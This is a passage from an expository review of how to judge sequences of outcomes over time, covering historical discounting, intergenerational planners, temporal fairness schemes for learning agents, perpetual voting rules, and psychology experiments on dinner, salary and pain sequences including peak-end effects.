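With $\eta = 1$, Nadia follows her original plan forever, and with $\eta = 0$, she starts afresh every day. If $\eta = 0.95$, she still plays on the first day and works on the second, but the weight of play settles at about 0.11 instead of falling towards zero. Suppose three weeks later she can go to a concert worth 4 to her as play. Under the original plan she would have to miss it, because its value on the first day was negligible. With historical discounting, it is worth about 0.42 by then, against 0.3 for work, so she goes. This departs from her original plan, but it's hard to see what she would gain by keeping to it.

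Pitis also tries the rule on someone whose tastes change. Over the first ten days, the ordinary liking for play gives way to a liking for occasional play, which has a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards play only after a long enough break. The last column gives the value of each outcome by the standards of the first day:

| $\eta$ | What happens | Value on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
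| 0.5 | Play for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Play once, work for 14 days, then play every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Play once, work for 50 days, then play every 10 days | 3.198 |
| 1 | Play once, then always work | 3.200 |

With $\eta$ at 0.98, the first day's decision-maker loses almost nothing, and the new taste is eventually satisfied. The loss is small because this decision-maker hardly cares about the distant future. A very patient one would lose more. The method also doesn't determine how quickly the past should lose its influence. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), on automatic control for groups of people, treats this as an open design question, and mentions a society that thinks the way a resource was shared ten years ago shouldn't affect decisions now.

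Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, keep dynamic consistency and instead weaken the usual requirement that the planner agree whenever everyone alive agrees. In their model, each generation lives for one period and cares about later generations' consumption as well as its own. The planner must agree only when everyone in the present generation and every later one agrees, so it may refuse to let a selfish generation ruin the environment.

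This makes a constant discount factor possible. Suppose each generation has one person with a discount factor of 0.5 and one with 0.8, who like the same things. If the planner gives the two equal weight, the first generation values the three periods at 1, 0.65 and 0.445. The planner can then add small amounts for the later generations:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, weight 1 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.445 |
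| Second generation, weight 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0325 |
| Third generation, weight 0.0125 | 0 | 0 | 0.0125 |
| Total | 1 | 0.7 | 0.49 |

The totals exactly match those of a planner with a discount factor of 0.7, and everyone has some influence on them. Feng and Ke prove that when people have the same tastes and each discounts at a constant rate, the planner can use any discount factor above the least patient person's, which is 0.5 here. When tastes differ, as they normally would, and the time horizon is long enough, the planner generally has to be more patient than the most patient person, which here means a discount factor above 0.8.

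Their result also changes the verdict on plans A and B. The planner who chose A (10, 10, 10) overruled two people who both wanted B (11, 4, 16). If the second period belongs to a new generation, its impatient member would rather have 10 than 4, so the preference for B is no longer unanimous.

### Imposing one discount factor

Feng and Ke's theorem supports using a planner with a single discount factor, but it depends on having later generations to consult. For a fixed group, a more direct proposal is to decide on the right discount factor and apply it to everyone's rewards. Pitis mentions that an "objective" time preference would remove the impossibility, but leaves open whether such a preference exists.

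The proposal makes Nadia consistent, but it makes her play every day. If play and work have the same discount factor, whatever it is, each day offers 0.5 for play and 0.3 for work, so she always chooses play. We could avoid this by also lowering the reward for play, but then we would have to decide how much a day of play is worth compared with a day of work, and the discount factor doesn't determine that.

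People often have good reasons to discount the future differently, though it may be reasonable to correct a discount factor that rests on a mistake. Jackson and Yariv cite Browning's analysis of Canadian data, which suggests that the wife of a 65-year-old man can expect about 50 percent more remaining years of life than he can. She therefore has more reason to care about their savings twenty years from now, and a planner who gave them both the same discount factor would ignore this.

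### Putting up with inconsistency

The remaining option is to let the group change its mind. *Decreasing Impatience* (2021) reports Hayashi's point that we needn't insist on dynamic consistency when a society's preferences don't depend on history. Millner and Heal think that allowing for changes of mind describes some decisions realistically. In their example, a nation finds an oil deposit that will last for generations, and in each period the citizens then alive vote on how much to extract. The people who made the earlier plan may no longer be around to defend it. Millner and Heal add that this doesn't show the nation ought to decide that way.

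Some economists apply sophisticated choice to groups. They assume that a group will keep changing its mind and ask what it should do in that case. *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates* (2023) does this for decisions about when to stop, and *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026) does it for a company whose shareholders discount dividends differently. This approach can help when acting now limits what the group can do later, but Nadia's decisions don't limit one another.

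How much a group loses by tolerating inconsistency varies widely. Suppose Constantine and Patience plan to wait for the 15 units but then take the 10 units a day earlier instead. By their original valuation, they end up with 13 instead of 13.35, a loss of less than 3 percent. Nadia ends up with 1.00 instead of 3.20, a loss of more than two thirds, because she makes the same small exception every day.

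## Scoring a trajectory for several stakeholders, with simulations

If Constantine and Patience had the same discount factor, they would agree about when to wait, but someone might still have to judge a series of decisions that went well for one and badly for the other. Adding their totals together doesn't show how the benefits were divided. If three children each value a doughnut at 1, handing out 24 doughnuts scores 24 whether each child gets eight or one child gets them all. An evaluator who cares about the difference has to keep a separate running total for each child and decide how to combine the totals and when to check them.

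### When to look

Alamdari and colleagues turn these decisions into three functions, which together make up a *fairness scheme*. The *status function* $U$ takes the trajectory so far and gives one number for each stakeholder, measuring how well things have gone for them. The *filter function* $B$ picks the moments to assess. The *extended aggregation function* $W_{\text{ex}}$ combines the numbers for all the stakeholders at all those moments into a single score:

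$$W_{\text{ex}}\big(U(\tau_{t_1}),\, U(\tau_{t_2}),\, \ldots,\, U(\tau_{t_k})\big)$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the trajectory up to step $t$, and $t_1, \ldots, t_k$ are the moments that $B$ picks. There are four main kinds of assessment:

- *Long-term* assessment uses only the stakeholders' status at the end.
- *Periodic* assessment uses their status at regular intervals, such as every month.
- *Anytime* assessment uses their status after every step.
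- *Bounded* assessment uses their status whenever the history meets some condition, such as the delivery of another million doses.

In the vaccine example, 80,000 doses go to countries A and B over four months, either to A first or to both countries every month. We can add a third plan, in which A and B receive 20,000 doses in alternate months. If a country's status is the number of doses it has received so far, the worse-off country has the following at each monthly check:

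| Plan | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 0 | 0 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Alternate months | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Shared every month | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |

The worse-off country ends with 40,000 doses under every plan, so a long-term assessment scores them all the same. The sums differ because early doses count at more of the checks. If the evaluator checks only every second month, alternating and sharing both score 60,000, and A first scores 40,000.

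COVAX, the international programme for distributing COVID vaccines, similarly aimed for participating countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm took past allocations into account. Countries differ in size, so a fair status function for such a programme would presumably measure the share of each population that had received doses.

More frequent checks aren't always better. If three children receive doughnuts one at a time, they can have equal numbers only after every third doughnut, so no server could satisfy a rule that required equality after each one. Klassen and colleagues make the same point about a robot that delivers goods in rounds. Halfway through a round, it may seem to be ignoring people it hasn't reached yet.

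### Combining people before times

The sums in the table are *timepoint-first*: they combine the stakeholders within each month and then combine the months. This can hide who did badly. Suppose two people receive (2, 0) in one period and (0, 2) in the next. If we score each period by its worst-off member, the total is $0 + 0 = 0$. The total is also 0 if they receive (2, 0) twice, although the second person then gets nothing in either period.

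Keeping running totals solves this particular problem. The totals in the first case are (2, 0) and then (2, 2), which score 0 + 2 = 2. In the second they are (2, 0) and then (4, 0), which score 0. But there are other cases in which running totals aren't enough. Ann and Ben share four treats, one a week:

| Who gets each treat | Running totals (Ann, Ben) | Worse-off person's totals |
|---|---|---|
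| Ann, Ben, Ben, Ann | (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2) | 0, 1, 1, 2 |
| Ann, Ben, Ann, Ben | (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2) | 0, 1, 1, 2 |

In the second order, Ben is never ahead, and Ann is ahead half the time. Any timepoint-first rule that treats the two children alike gives both orders the same score, because in any given week the same two numbers appear in both.

Alamdari and colleagues suggest a measure that adds up, over all the checks, the difference between a person's status and the average. In the first order, Ann is half a treat ahead of the average in the first week and half a treat behind in the third, so her differences add up to 0, and so do Ben's. In the second order, hers add up to 1 and his to −1. The extended aggregation function can then add the squares of these sums and take the negative of the total, which gives the first order a score of 0 and the second a score of −2.

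This measure assumes that being ahead later makes up for being behind earlier. That seems right for treats but wrong for vaccines if a country is short of doses during one wave of a disease and has more than its share during the next, since the later doses can't help people who died in the first wave. The measure would still give a perfect score if the two imbalances were equally large and lasted equally long. So an evaluator has to decide whether a later benefit compensates for an earlier loss before choosing the order of aggregation.

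### How much to remember

Anyone using such a scheme has to be able to work out each person's current status. Alamdari and colleagues prove two theorems about when a finite memory is enough for this. The memory has a fixed number of possible states, and after each step its next state depends only on its current state, the action and the new situation. Such a memory is sufficient exactly when the status function meets two conditions:

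1. It has only finitely many possible values.
2. For each value, a regular expression can describe the histories that produce it.

Reward machines are also limited to patterns that regular expressions can describe. "Who got the last doughnut" meets both conditions. A running total over an unlimited number of doughnuts fails the first because it can grow forever. A finite memory can hold the totals over a fixed period, but it may need to be large. Five customers who share at most 100 doughnuts can have about 97 million combinations of totals.

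Knowing everyone's status isn't always enough to choose well. If the score depends on the worst moment so far, the decision-maker also has to remember how bad that moment was. If the score is checked every second month, they have to know whether the month is odd or even. But if the score depends only on the difference between two people's totals, the decision-maker can track that difference instead of the totals.

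Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, object that full records become unmanageable over long periods. Suppose a program records totals in intervals of 0.1, and each person can gain up to 1 at every step. After 1,000 steps it needs about 10,000 intervals for each person. Kumar and Yeoh propose to shrink the old total at each step before adding the latest gain:

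$$Z_i^{t} = \gamma_p\, Z_i^{t-1} + u_i^{t}$$

With $\gamma_p = 0.9$, the total cannot exceed $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, so about 100 intervals per person are enough for any length of time. Rounding is still necessary because a bounded total can take infinitely many values. In the experiments, a learning program found fair policies with these discounted totals, but failed with full records as the period grew longer.

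Kumar and Yeoh also think that forgetting can be fairer. In their example, Alice is the only participant for ten steps, and then Bob joins. If she gained 1 at each step and the aim is to raise the lower total, Bob must get the next ten gains if nothing is forgotten. With $\gamma_p = 0.9$, Alice's total has already shrunk to about 6.5 when he arrives, and he overtakes her after five. This seems reasonable if Bob was somewhere else. But if he was waiting unserved the whole time, the totals are the same, and the discount halves what he could fairly claim. An evaluator who wants to treat the two cases differently has to record when each person arrived.

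### Doughnuts and loans

Alamdari and colleagues tested different kinds of memory in two simulations. In the first, a shop bakes one doughnut at each of 100 steps. Each of five customers is at the counter with a probability of 0.8, and the server chooses one of them to receive the doughnut. If that customer is absent, the doughnut goes to waste. The server is a learning program that gets a reward of

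$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \log(U_i + 1)$$

after each step, where $U_i$ is the number of doughnuts customer $i$ has received so far, or 0 if it wasted the doughnut. This is the logarithm of *Nash welfare*, the product of everyone's status, after adding 1 to each status so that customers with no doughnuts don't reduce the product to zero. It favours equal shares, because a customer's first doughnut adds more than the tenth.

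The simulation compared several servers:

- *Full* remembered every customer's total.
- *Min* remembered only how far each customer was ahead of the one with the fewest.
- *Reset* remembered the totals but set them all to zero whenever they were equal.
- *RNN* had no separate record, but used a recurrent neural network that could learn to retain information about earlier steps.
- *FairQCM*, the method that Alamdari and colleagues proposed, remembered the totals and also learned from imaginary cases.
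- *Oracle* took turns in the best way and *Random* chose at random, both without learning anything.

FairQCM can learn from imaginary cases because the customers' totals don't affect who comes to the counter. After each real step, it calculates what its reward would have been if every customer had already had one or two more doughnuts, and learns from up to 32 such cases. These cases have to be chosen before the outcome is known. A program that added imaginary cases only after winning a lottery, for example, would overestimate its chances of winning.

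FairQCM achieved higher welfare than the other learning methods over ten runs. RNN did better than some of the others and learned sooner not to waste doughnuts. FairQCM again did best in a smaller version with three customers and twelve steps, where the programs learned a table of values instead of training a neural network.

Full and FairQCM kept the same totals in memory in this simulation, so the difference between them comes from the imaginary cases. Every learning method also kept some record of the past, so the results are useful to someone training a program but don't measure how much fairness a server loses by ignoring the past altogether.

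In a simpler version of the shop, all five customers are always at the counter. A server who follows a fixed rule and looks only at the counter will give all 100 doughnuts to the same person. The final welfare is $\log 101 \approx 4.6$, compared with $5 \log 21 \approx 15.2$ for taking turns. A server with no memory who draws lots does almost as well as one who takes turns, with an average of about 15.1. After the first five doughnuts, though, drawing lots averages only 2.95, compared with 3.47 for taking turns, because somebody has usually had two doughnuts while somebody else has had none. Remembering the past therefore matters most when the series is short or people care about fairness along the way.

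The second simulation is about lending. A bank chooses one applicant at each of 40 steps from two groups of two people. An applicant's credit score is the probability that they will repay. It starts at 0.5 in group A and 0.9 in group B, rises by 0.1 after a repayment and falls by 0.1 after a default, but always stays between 0.2 and 0.9. The bank gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 1 from a default. Its fairness score at each step is

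$$-\,\Big|\,\text{loans to A so far} - \text{loans to B so far}\,\Big|$$

and it faces large penalties for lending to someone who didn't apply or for missing a profit margin of 10 percent at the end.

A bank that judged each loan by its expected profit would prefer group B, since a first loan earns an average of 0.8 from B and 0 from A. Alternating between the groups would still earn about 0.4 per loan at the start. The order of the loans also matters, even when both groups receive the same number. If the bank lends 20 times to B and then 20 times to A, the difference between the groups' loan counts, summed after each loan, is 400 before discounting. If it alternates, the sum is 20.

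FairQCM again got the best fairness scores, and RNN again beat some of the other methods. All the methods reached the target profit. FairQCM used the same memory as Min here, so its advantage must again come from the imaginary cases.

The status function in this simulation counts loans, whether or not they help the borrower. A loan to someone who then defaults lowers their credit score, yet it improves the fairness score whenever their group is behind. An evaluator who cared about the borrowers' prospects would need a different status function, and better memory wouldn't fix this one.

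### Dinner for five friends

Temporal pluralism can help when no single decision would satisfy everyone. Klassen and colleagues suggest that the simplest standard for it might be to satisfy each stakeholder a fair fraction of the time. Sorensen and others proposed a similar idea for language models, *distributional pluralism*, in which a model gives each answer about as often as people in some population would. But satisfying everyone the right number of times may not be enough if some times matter more than others.

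Their main example is an AI assistant that books restaurants for five friends. A friend's status is the number of times the group has gone to a restaurant of the kind she prefers. The filter selects every tenth dinner for a check, and the score is the product of all five friends' statuses at all the checks. The score treats each friend at each check as a separate person.

Suppose three of the friends want French food and two want Indian food. With six French and four Indian dinners in every ten, the product is $6^3 \times 4^2 = 3{,}456$ at the first check and $12^3 \times 8^2 = 110{,}592$ at the second. If the assistant books eight French dinners in the first ten and four in the next ten, the product is the same at the second check but falls to 2,048 at the first, so the overall score is about 41 percent lower. If the first ten dinners are all French, the overall score is zero whatever happens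 later.

We can multiply the numbers in any order, so this score is the same whether we combine people first or times first. It therefore has the same weakness as the scores for Ann and Ben. If two friends' totals at successive checks are (6, 4) and (9, 11), their product is the same as for (6, 4) and (11, 9), even though the same friend is behind both times in the second case.

Klassen and colleagues' scheme scores a series of dinners but gives no method for choosing tonight's restaurant. The restaurant example comes from *Perpetual Voting* (Lackner, 2020), which introduced voting rules that take past decisions into account. Each week, every voter approves one or more alternatives, and the rule selects one without information about what people will want later. If the friends voted each week without regard to past decisions, French food would always win by three votes to two.

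Under one of Lackner's rules, *Perpetual Consensus*, each friend starts with one point and receives another after every decision. The alternative whose supporters have the most points wins. Those supporters then pay five points between them, one for each member of the group:

| Week | Points per French supporter | Points per Indian supporter | French total | Indian total | Dinner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
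| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | French |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | Indian |
| 3 | 4/3 | 1/2 | 4 | 1 | French |
| 4 | 2/3 | 3/2 | 2 | 3 | Indian |
| 5 | 5/3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | French |

By the sixth week everyone has one point again, and the cycle repeats. The friends get French food exactly 60 percent of the time, without anyone having to set that target.

Lackner checked eight rules for three properties. The first is that each side gets its proportional share if people's wishes never change. The second is that a unanimous decision doesn't affect the others, because otherwise someone could manipulate the process by adding uncontroversial items to the agenda. The third is a limit on how many times in a row a person can lose. Only Perpetual Consensus has all three. With five voters, it guarantees that nobody loses ten times in a row. Another rule, *Perpetual Reset*, guarantees that nobody loses eight times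 in a row, but it would have the five friends alternate between the two cuisines, which gives the two Indian supporters half the dinners instead of two fifths.

It isn't always possible to give everyone their share. Suppose eight friends choose between two restaurants on each of three evenings, and each friend has a different one of the eight possible patterns of preferences. Every evening, four of them prefer each restaurant, so each friend might expect to get her way at least once. But whatever the group chooses, one friend wanted the opposite every evening and loses all three times. Lackner therefore measured how often voters received their share instead of requiring that they always do.

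He simulated 10,000 series of 20 decisions by 20 voters, split into groups of 14 and 6. This time the comparison included methods that ignore past decisions. Ordinary approval voting was among the worst methods, both at giving voters their share and at spreading influence equally. So was a method that draws lots each time to decide whose wishes take priority, even though it treats everyone alike in the long run. *Perpetual Quota*, which gives more weight to voters who have received less than their share, generally did best, partly because it is designed to do well on one of the two measures.

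A rule that takes points from people when they win also encourages them to hide their preferences. If a friend is sure that the others will choose French food anyway, she can pretend not to want it, enjoy the dinner and keep her points. *Online Temporal Voting* (2026) finds that preventing all such manipulation remains difficult, though voting rules can prevent a more limited form of it.

### Planning ahead

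A planner who knows everyone's wishes in advance can plan the whole series of decisions at once. *Full Justified Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026) considers an AI assistant that plans a week of activities after each participant has said what she would enjoy on each day. Its standard of fairness is based on what a group could obtain if it controlled a share of the days proportional to its size. Checking this directly would be slow, because 20 people can form more than a million groups. The paper introduces a stronger standard that an efficient algorithm can achieve and verify, so an evaluator could also use it to audit someone else's plan.

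In *Temporal Fairness in Multiwinner Voting*, Elkind, Obraztsova and Teh (2024) bring together many models of repeated voting, including ones in which people elect a whole committee each time. They distinguish fairness over the whole period from fairness at specified intervals, much as Alamdari and colleagues distinguish long-term from periodic assessment. They also suggest limiting how long anyone can go without a certain benefit. A fairness scheme could include such a limit by defining each person's status as the number of steps since they last got what they wanted.

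Torres, Zehtabi and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems*, are concerned with planners who inherit an unfair record. Over four semesters, one lecturer has taught 8.5 courses and another 3.5. There are three courses to assign next semester. Torres and colleagues measure fairness as 1 minus the gap between the lecturers' loads divided by the total load:

| Courses next semester | Fairness of that semester | Fairness including the past |
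|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 0 and 3 | 0.00 | 0.87 |

The assignment that looks worst by itself does the most to even out the lecturers' total workloads. If they split the work equally from now on, the gap of five courses will never close, though the measure will slowly improve because the total keeps growing. Discounting the past makes the measure improve faster, but the first lecturer will still have taught five more courses than the second. The measure reaches 0.99 after five semesters with a discount factor of 0.5 per semester, and after 26 with a factor of 0.9.

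In their most striking example, which assumes no earlier history, two lecturers share two courses a semester for four semesters. One teaches twice as well as her colleague but will be on sabbatical for the last two semesters. A planner who considers one semester at a time splits the work equally until she leaves, so she teaches two courses in all and her colleague teaches six. A planner who looks ahead has her teach all four courses before the sabbatical and her colleague all four during it. The second plan is fairer overall and raises total teaching quality from 10 to 12. But if we score each semester by dividing the smaller load by the larger, the first plan scores 1, 1, 0 and 0, while the second scores 0 every time. Adding up these scores therefore favours the first plan, even though it is worse on both overall fairness and teaching quality.

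### How long a turn should last

*Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) observes that a long record can look fair even when parts of it are not, and that fairness over short periods doesn't guarantee fairness over longer ones. For example, a monthly check that ignores differences of 2 percent will pass a programme that sends 10,100 doses to one country and 9,900 to another. If each check covers only that month's doses, the programme can pass every check for five years while the gap grows to 12,000 doses.

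Tying the checks to events doesn't avoid the difficulty. If the evaluator checks only after every 40,000 doses, and deliveries stop for six months after A has received 30,000, there will be no check during those six months, when B most needs one. The right interval depends on how long people can reasonably wait, which no theorem can determine. That time differs between vaccines and restaurants, and the stakeholders may disagree about it.

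Some people also need their turns to be consecutive. Suppose a sculptor and a dance group share a studio for ten days. The sculptor needs five days in a row, since her clay will dry out if she leaves it, while the dancers can use any five days. If they alternate, each has the studio for five days, but the sculptor finishes nothing. She would do much better with the first five days, and the dancers would do just as well with the last five. Yet suppose status is the number of days each has had the studio so far, and we score a plan by adding up the lower of the two totals each day. Then alternating scores 25 and the better plan scores 15.

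Klassen and colleagues recognize that temporally extended preferences can complicate turn-taking in this way, and their scheme can handle the sculptor's preference. We can give her a status of 0 until she has had five days in a row and 1 after that, and measure the dancers' status as the fraction of their five days they have had. Alternating scores 0, because the sculptor's status never rises, and the better plan scores $0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 1 = 3$. Lackner's rules can't take this information into account, because they let the sculptor approve of having the studio on Wednesday but not say that Wednesday is worthless to her without Thursday.

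Even with an accurate status function, there may be no good way to share. If two sculptors each need the studio for six days in a row, only one can finish within ten days. The lower of their two statuses is then 0 whether one sculptor finishes or neither does, and so is the product. An evaluator who wants at least one sculpture has to use a different rule. She could also toss a coin for the studio, or give each sculptor ten days in turn. If they took turns, she would have to wait until the twentieth day to judge the arrangement, because on the tenth it would look as though one sculptor had been given everything.

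## Experiments on how people judge sequences

The sculptor, the diners and the self-torturer are imaginary, but since the 1980s psychologists and economists have asked real students, museum visitors and hospital patients about sequences of dinners, weekends, snacks and pains. Many seem to care about order, spacing or endings. But their answers also depend on how the researchers put the question, so it can be hard to tell whether people already had these preferences or formed them in response to the study.

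### A good dinner this month or next

Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, asked 95 Harvard undergraduates whether they would rather have a free dinner at a fancy French restaurant or at a local Greek one. Of the 86 percent who chose the French restaurant, 80 percent said they would rather go in one month than in two. When these same students then imagined having both dinners, a month apart, 57 percent put the Greek dinner first.

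Different weights for the two months can't explain both answers, because someone who wants the French dinner sooner must give the first month more weight, while someone who wants it after the Greek dinner must give the second month more. Since 80 percent gave the first answer and 57 percent the second, at least 37 percent, or about 30 students, gave both.

The pattern was the same when dinner at home replaced the Greek dinner. This is odd, because most people eat at home on most nights, so a student who chose the French restaurant next month was already choosing an ordinary dinner the month after, whether or not anyone mentioned it. Loewenstein and Prelec conclude that being reminded of the dinner at home made people want to save the better dinner for last.

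People make similar choices about pay. *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 2008) describes a 1991 study by George Loewenstein and Nachum Sicherman in which 83 percent preferred a salary that rose from \$23,000 to \$27,000 over five years to one that fell from \$27,000 to \$23,000. If the salary changed by \$1,000 a year and savings earned 5 percent, someone with the falling salary could save \$4,000 in the first year and \$2,000 in the second, spend as much each year as the rising salary would have paid, and have about \$1,080 left at the end. *Negative Time Preference* (Loewenstein and Prelec, 1991) reports that pointing out this kind of advantage didn't change many people's preferences.

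The people who preferred the rising salary may have had good reasons. A person may look forward to a raise, or get used to each year's income and feel any drop as a loss. But Frederick and Loewenstein suspect that some people also imagine the series continuing, with \$28,000 after \$27,000 and \$22,000 after \$23,000, even when researchers tell them not to. Those people would think the rising salary pays more in total, so an ordinary sum of step scores would fit their preference.

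In a third example, Loewenstein and Prelec had 48 museum visitors schedule two weekend trips, one to see friends and one to see an abrasive aunt who was a terrible cook. When the trips were on consecutive weekends, 90 percent wanted to see the aunt first, but only 52 percent did when the trips were six months apart, so at least 18 of the 48 changed the order. Loewenstein and Prelec think people treat two neighbouring weekends as a sequence that ought to improve, and two distant ones as separate events.

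Read and Loewenstein (1995), in *Diversification Bias*, later varied the order of the questions and found that it made a large difference. When the gap was six months, 39 percent of people who had just answered the question about consecutive weekends wanted to see the aunt first, compared with 75 percent of those who got the six-month question first. As Frederick and Loewenstein point out, people might also want to get the aunt's visit over with if it were the only trip, in which case the answers about consecutive weekends would have little to do with sequences.

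### Adding a lobster dinner

A preference for improvement can still fit a sum of step scores, as Slote's weights for the stages of a life showed. A better test of separability over time comes from a 1987 study by Loewenstein, in which 37 Yale undergraduates chose between A and B below, and then between C and D:

| | First weekend | Second weekend | Third weekend | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
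| A | French restaurant | Home | Home | 16% |
| B | Home | French restaurant | Home | 84% |
| C | French restaurant | Home | Lobster dinner | 54% |
| D | Home | French restaurant | Lobster dinner | 46% |

C and D are A and B with a lobster dinner at the end, so if separability held, anyone who chose B would also have chosen D. At least 38 percent of the students chose B and C instead. Loewenstein and Prelec explain this as a preference for spreading treats over the whole period. B puts the only treat in the middle and C puts one at each end, whereas D puts both in the last two weekends.

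Loewenstein and Prelec repeated the test with 51 museum visitors and added two more weekends at home, one after the first weekend and one before the last. Again, a large majority chose B but only about half chose D. The extra weekends rule out an explanation based on short-lived habits, like those of the man whose satisfaction depended on his spending the month before, because the lobster dinner now follows a night at home in both C and D. A scorer who looked only one weekend back would therefore add the same amount to each.

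Loewenstein and Prelec represent the two motives, improvement and even spreading, with a formula:

$$V = \sum_{t=1}^{n} u_t + \beta \sum_{t=1}^{n} d_t + \sigma \sum_{t=1}^{n} |d_t|, \qquad d_t = \frac{t}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i - \sum_{i=1}^{t} u_i$$

Here $u_t$ is the value of period $t$ by itself. To find $d_t$, we take what the person would have enjoyed by then if the same total came in equal amounts, and subtract what she has actually enjoyed. It is positive when the better part is still to come. A positive $\beta$ means that she likes improvement, and a negative $\sigma$ means that she dislikes unevenness. If a night at home is worth 0, the French dinner 1 and the lobster dinner 2, the four sequences come out as follows:

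| | Total value of the dinners | Improvement | Unevenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 2 |

B is better than A on both counts. D improves more than C but is less even, so the choice between them depends on whether improvement or evenness matters more. With $\beta = 0.2$ and $\sigma = -0.3$, for example, B scores 0.8 and A scores 0.5, while C scores 2.9 and D scores 2.8.

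To estimate the two weights, Loewenstein and Prelec had 52 museum visitors rate 30 arrangements of the same five weekends, of which one was very enjoyable, two fairly enjoyable and two boring. $\beta$ was positive for 77 percent of the visitors, and $\sigma$ was negative for 67 percent. The arrangement with the highest average rating, 7.3 out of 10, alternated between fairly enjoyable and boring weekends and finished with the very enjoyable one. The arrangement with the lowest, 3.3, started with the very enjoyable weekend and got worse from there. If we count a fairly enjoyable weekend as half as good as a very enjoyable one, the model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.52 with the ratings, compared with 0.38 for a discounted sum and only 0.08 for a discounted sum that had to favour earlier weekends.

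The estimates don't fit the lobster result very well. According to the formula, only someone who cares more about evenness than about improvement would choose both B and C. At most 13 of the 52 museum visitors (25 percent) had weights like that, while at least 38 percent of the Yale students made those choices. The two groups were different people, but the model probably leaves something out. For example, Loewenstein and Prelec noticed that people disliked having two boring weekends in a row more than the formula predicted.

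In a second study, 57 visitors rated sequences of five weekends that differed in only one weekend, which was either boring or very enjoyable. If separability held, changing that weekend would not affect how the other four ranked against other sets of four. Changing the second, third, fourth or fifth weekend did affect the ranking, and the evidence for the first was borderline. For example, a very enjoyable last weekend raised the rating of a sequence that had been getting worse much more than that of a sequence whose fourth weekend was already very enjoyable.

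Separability can also fail when people don't seem to care about the shape of the sequence. Read and Scholten (2012), in *Tradeoffs Between Sequences*, offered 132 people online a hypothetical choice between \$300 today and \$400 in 50 weeks, and 20 percent chose to wait. When both options also included \$350 in four weeks, 27 percent chose to wait. They set the amounts so that a preference for improving or evenly spread payments couldn't explain the change. They suggest that people add up the money and average the dates. The options would then look like \$650 in about two weeks and \$750 in about 28 weeks, which makes the wait seem 26 weeks long instead of 50.

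If this explanation is right, people in this study violated separability because they simplified a calculation, and an evaluator who built a preference for certain patterns of payment into their step scores would be copying a mistake. But the difference was only seven percentage points and barely statistically significant, so the result needs support from other experiments.

### A better ending

People also judge sequences after living through them. In a 1993 experiment, Daniel Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson, Charles Schreiber and Donald Redelmeier had 32 male students hold a hand in painfully cold 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the experimenters slowly raised the temperature to 15°C, which was still unpleasant but less so. When the students then chose which trial to repeat, 22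 picked the longer one.

The longer trial contains everything in the shorter one plus another half minute of discomfort, so if every second of discomfort counts against a trial, no sum of step scores can match these students' preference for the longer one. Laws of UX's *Peak-End Rule*, a guide for software designers, calls the study groundbreaking evidence that people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last one. A test of 32 men with a bucket of water is limited support for such a general claim, but Redelmeier and Kahneman found something similar in hospitals.

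In a 1996 study, 154 patients having a colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube) and 133 having lithotripsy (a procedure that breaks up kidney stones) reported their pain at regular intervals during the procedure. Afterwards they judged their total pain. Their judgements followed the worst pain they had reported and the pain in the last three minutes. The length of the procedure made little difference, although it ranged from a few minutes to more than an hour.

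This insensitivity to length is called *duration neglect*. Suppose one patient's pain is 2, 5 and 8 in successive minutes, and another's is 2, 5, 8, 5 and 2. The second patient has more pain in total, 22 against 15. But if both follow the *peak-end* pattern and remember the average of the worst moment and the last one, the first will remember the pain as an 8 and the second as a 5.

Procedures that end badly may differ in other ways, so a correlation like this doesn't prove that a gentler ending improves the memory. In 2003, Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman published a randomised trial with 682 colonoscopy patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for a short time at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. These patients rated the whole procedure 4.4 out of 10 for unpleasantness, compared with 4.9 in the other group,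 and over the following years they were somewhat more likely to come back for another colonoscopy. The difference in ratings was small, but if patients had judged the procedure by its total pain, the added discomfort would have made their ratings worse.

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results from studies of this kind. The correlation between people's overall judgements and the peak and end of their experience was 0.58 (95 percent confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66), and the effect of duration was close to zero. The average of all the moments predicted the judgements about as well as the peak and end did, so for many experiences, averaging the step scores would come equally close to what people say afterwards. Adding up the scores would give the wrong answer, because a sum grows with duration, which barely affects people's judgements.

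Alaybek and colleagues also found that the trend of an experience mattered less than its peak and end. This makes it harder to treat the pain studies and the dinner studies as evidence of a general preference for improvement. However, Stephanie Tully and Tom Meyvis argued in 2016 that people don't inherently give endings extra weight. In studies of everyday well-being, the effect of peaks and endings also depends on whether researchers ask people to judge a period in general or a more specific aspect of it.

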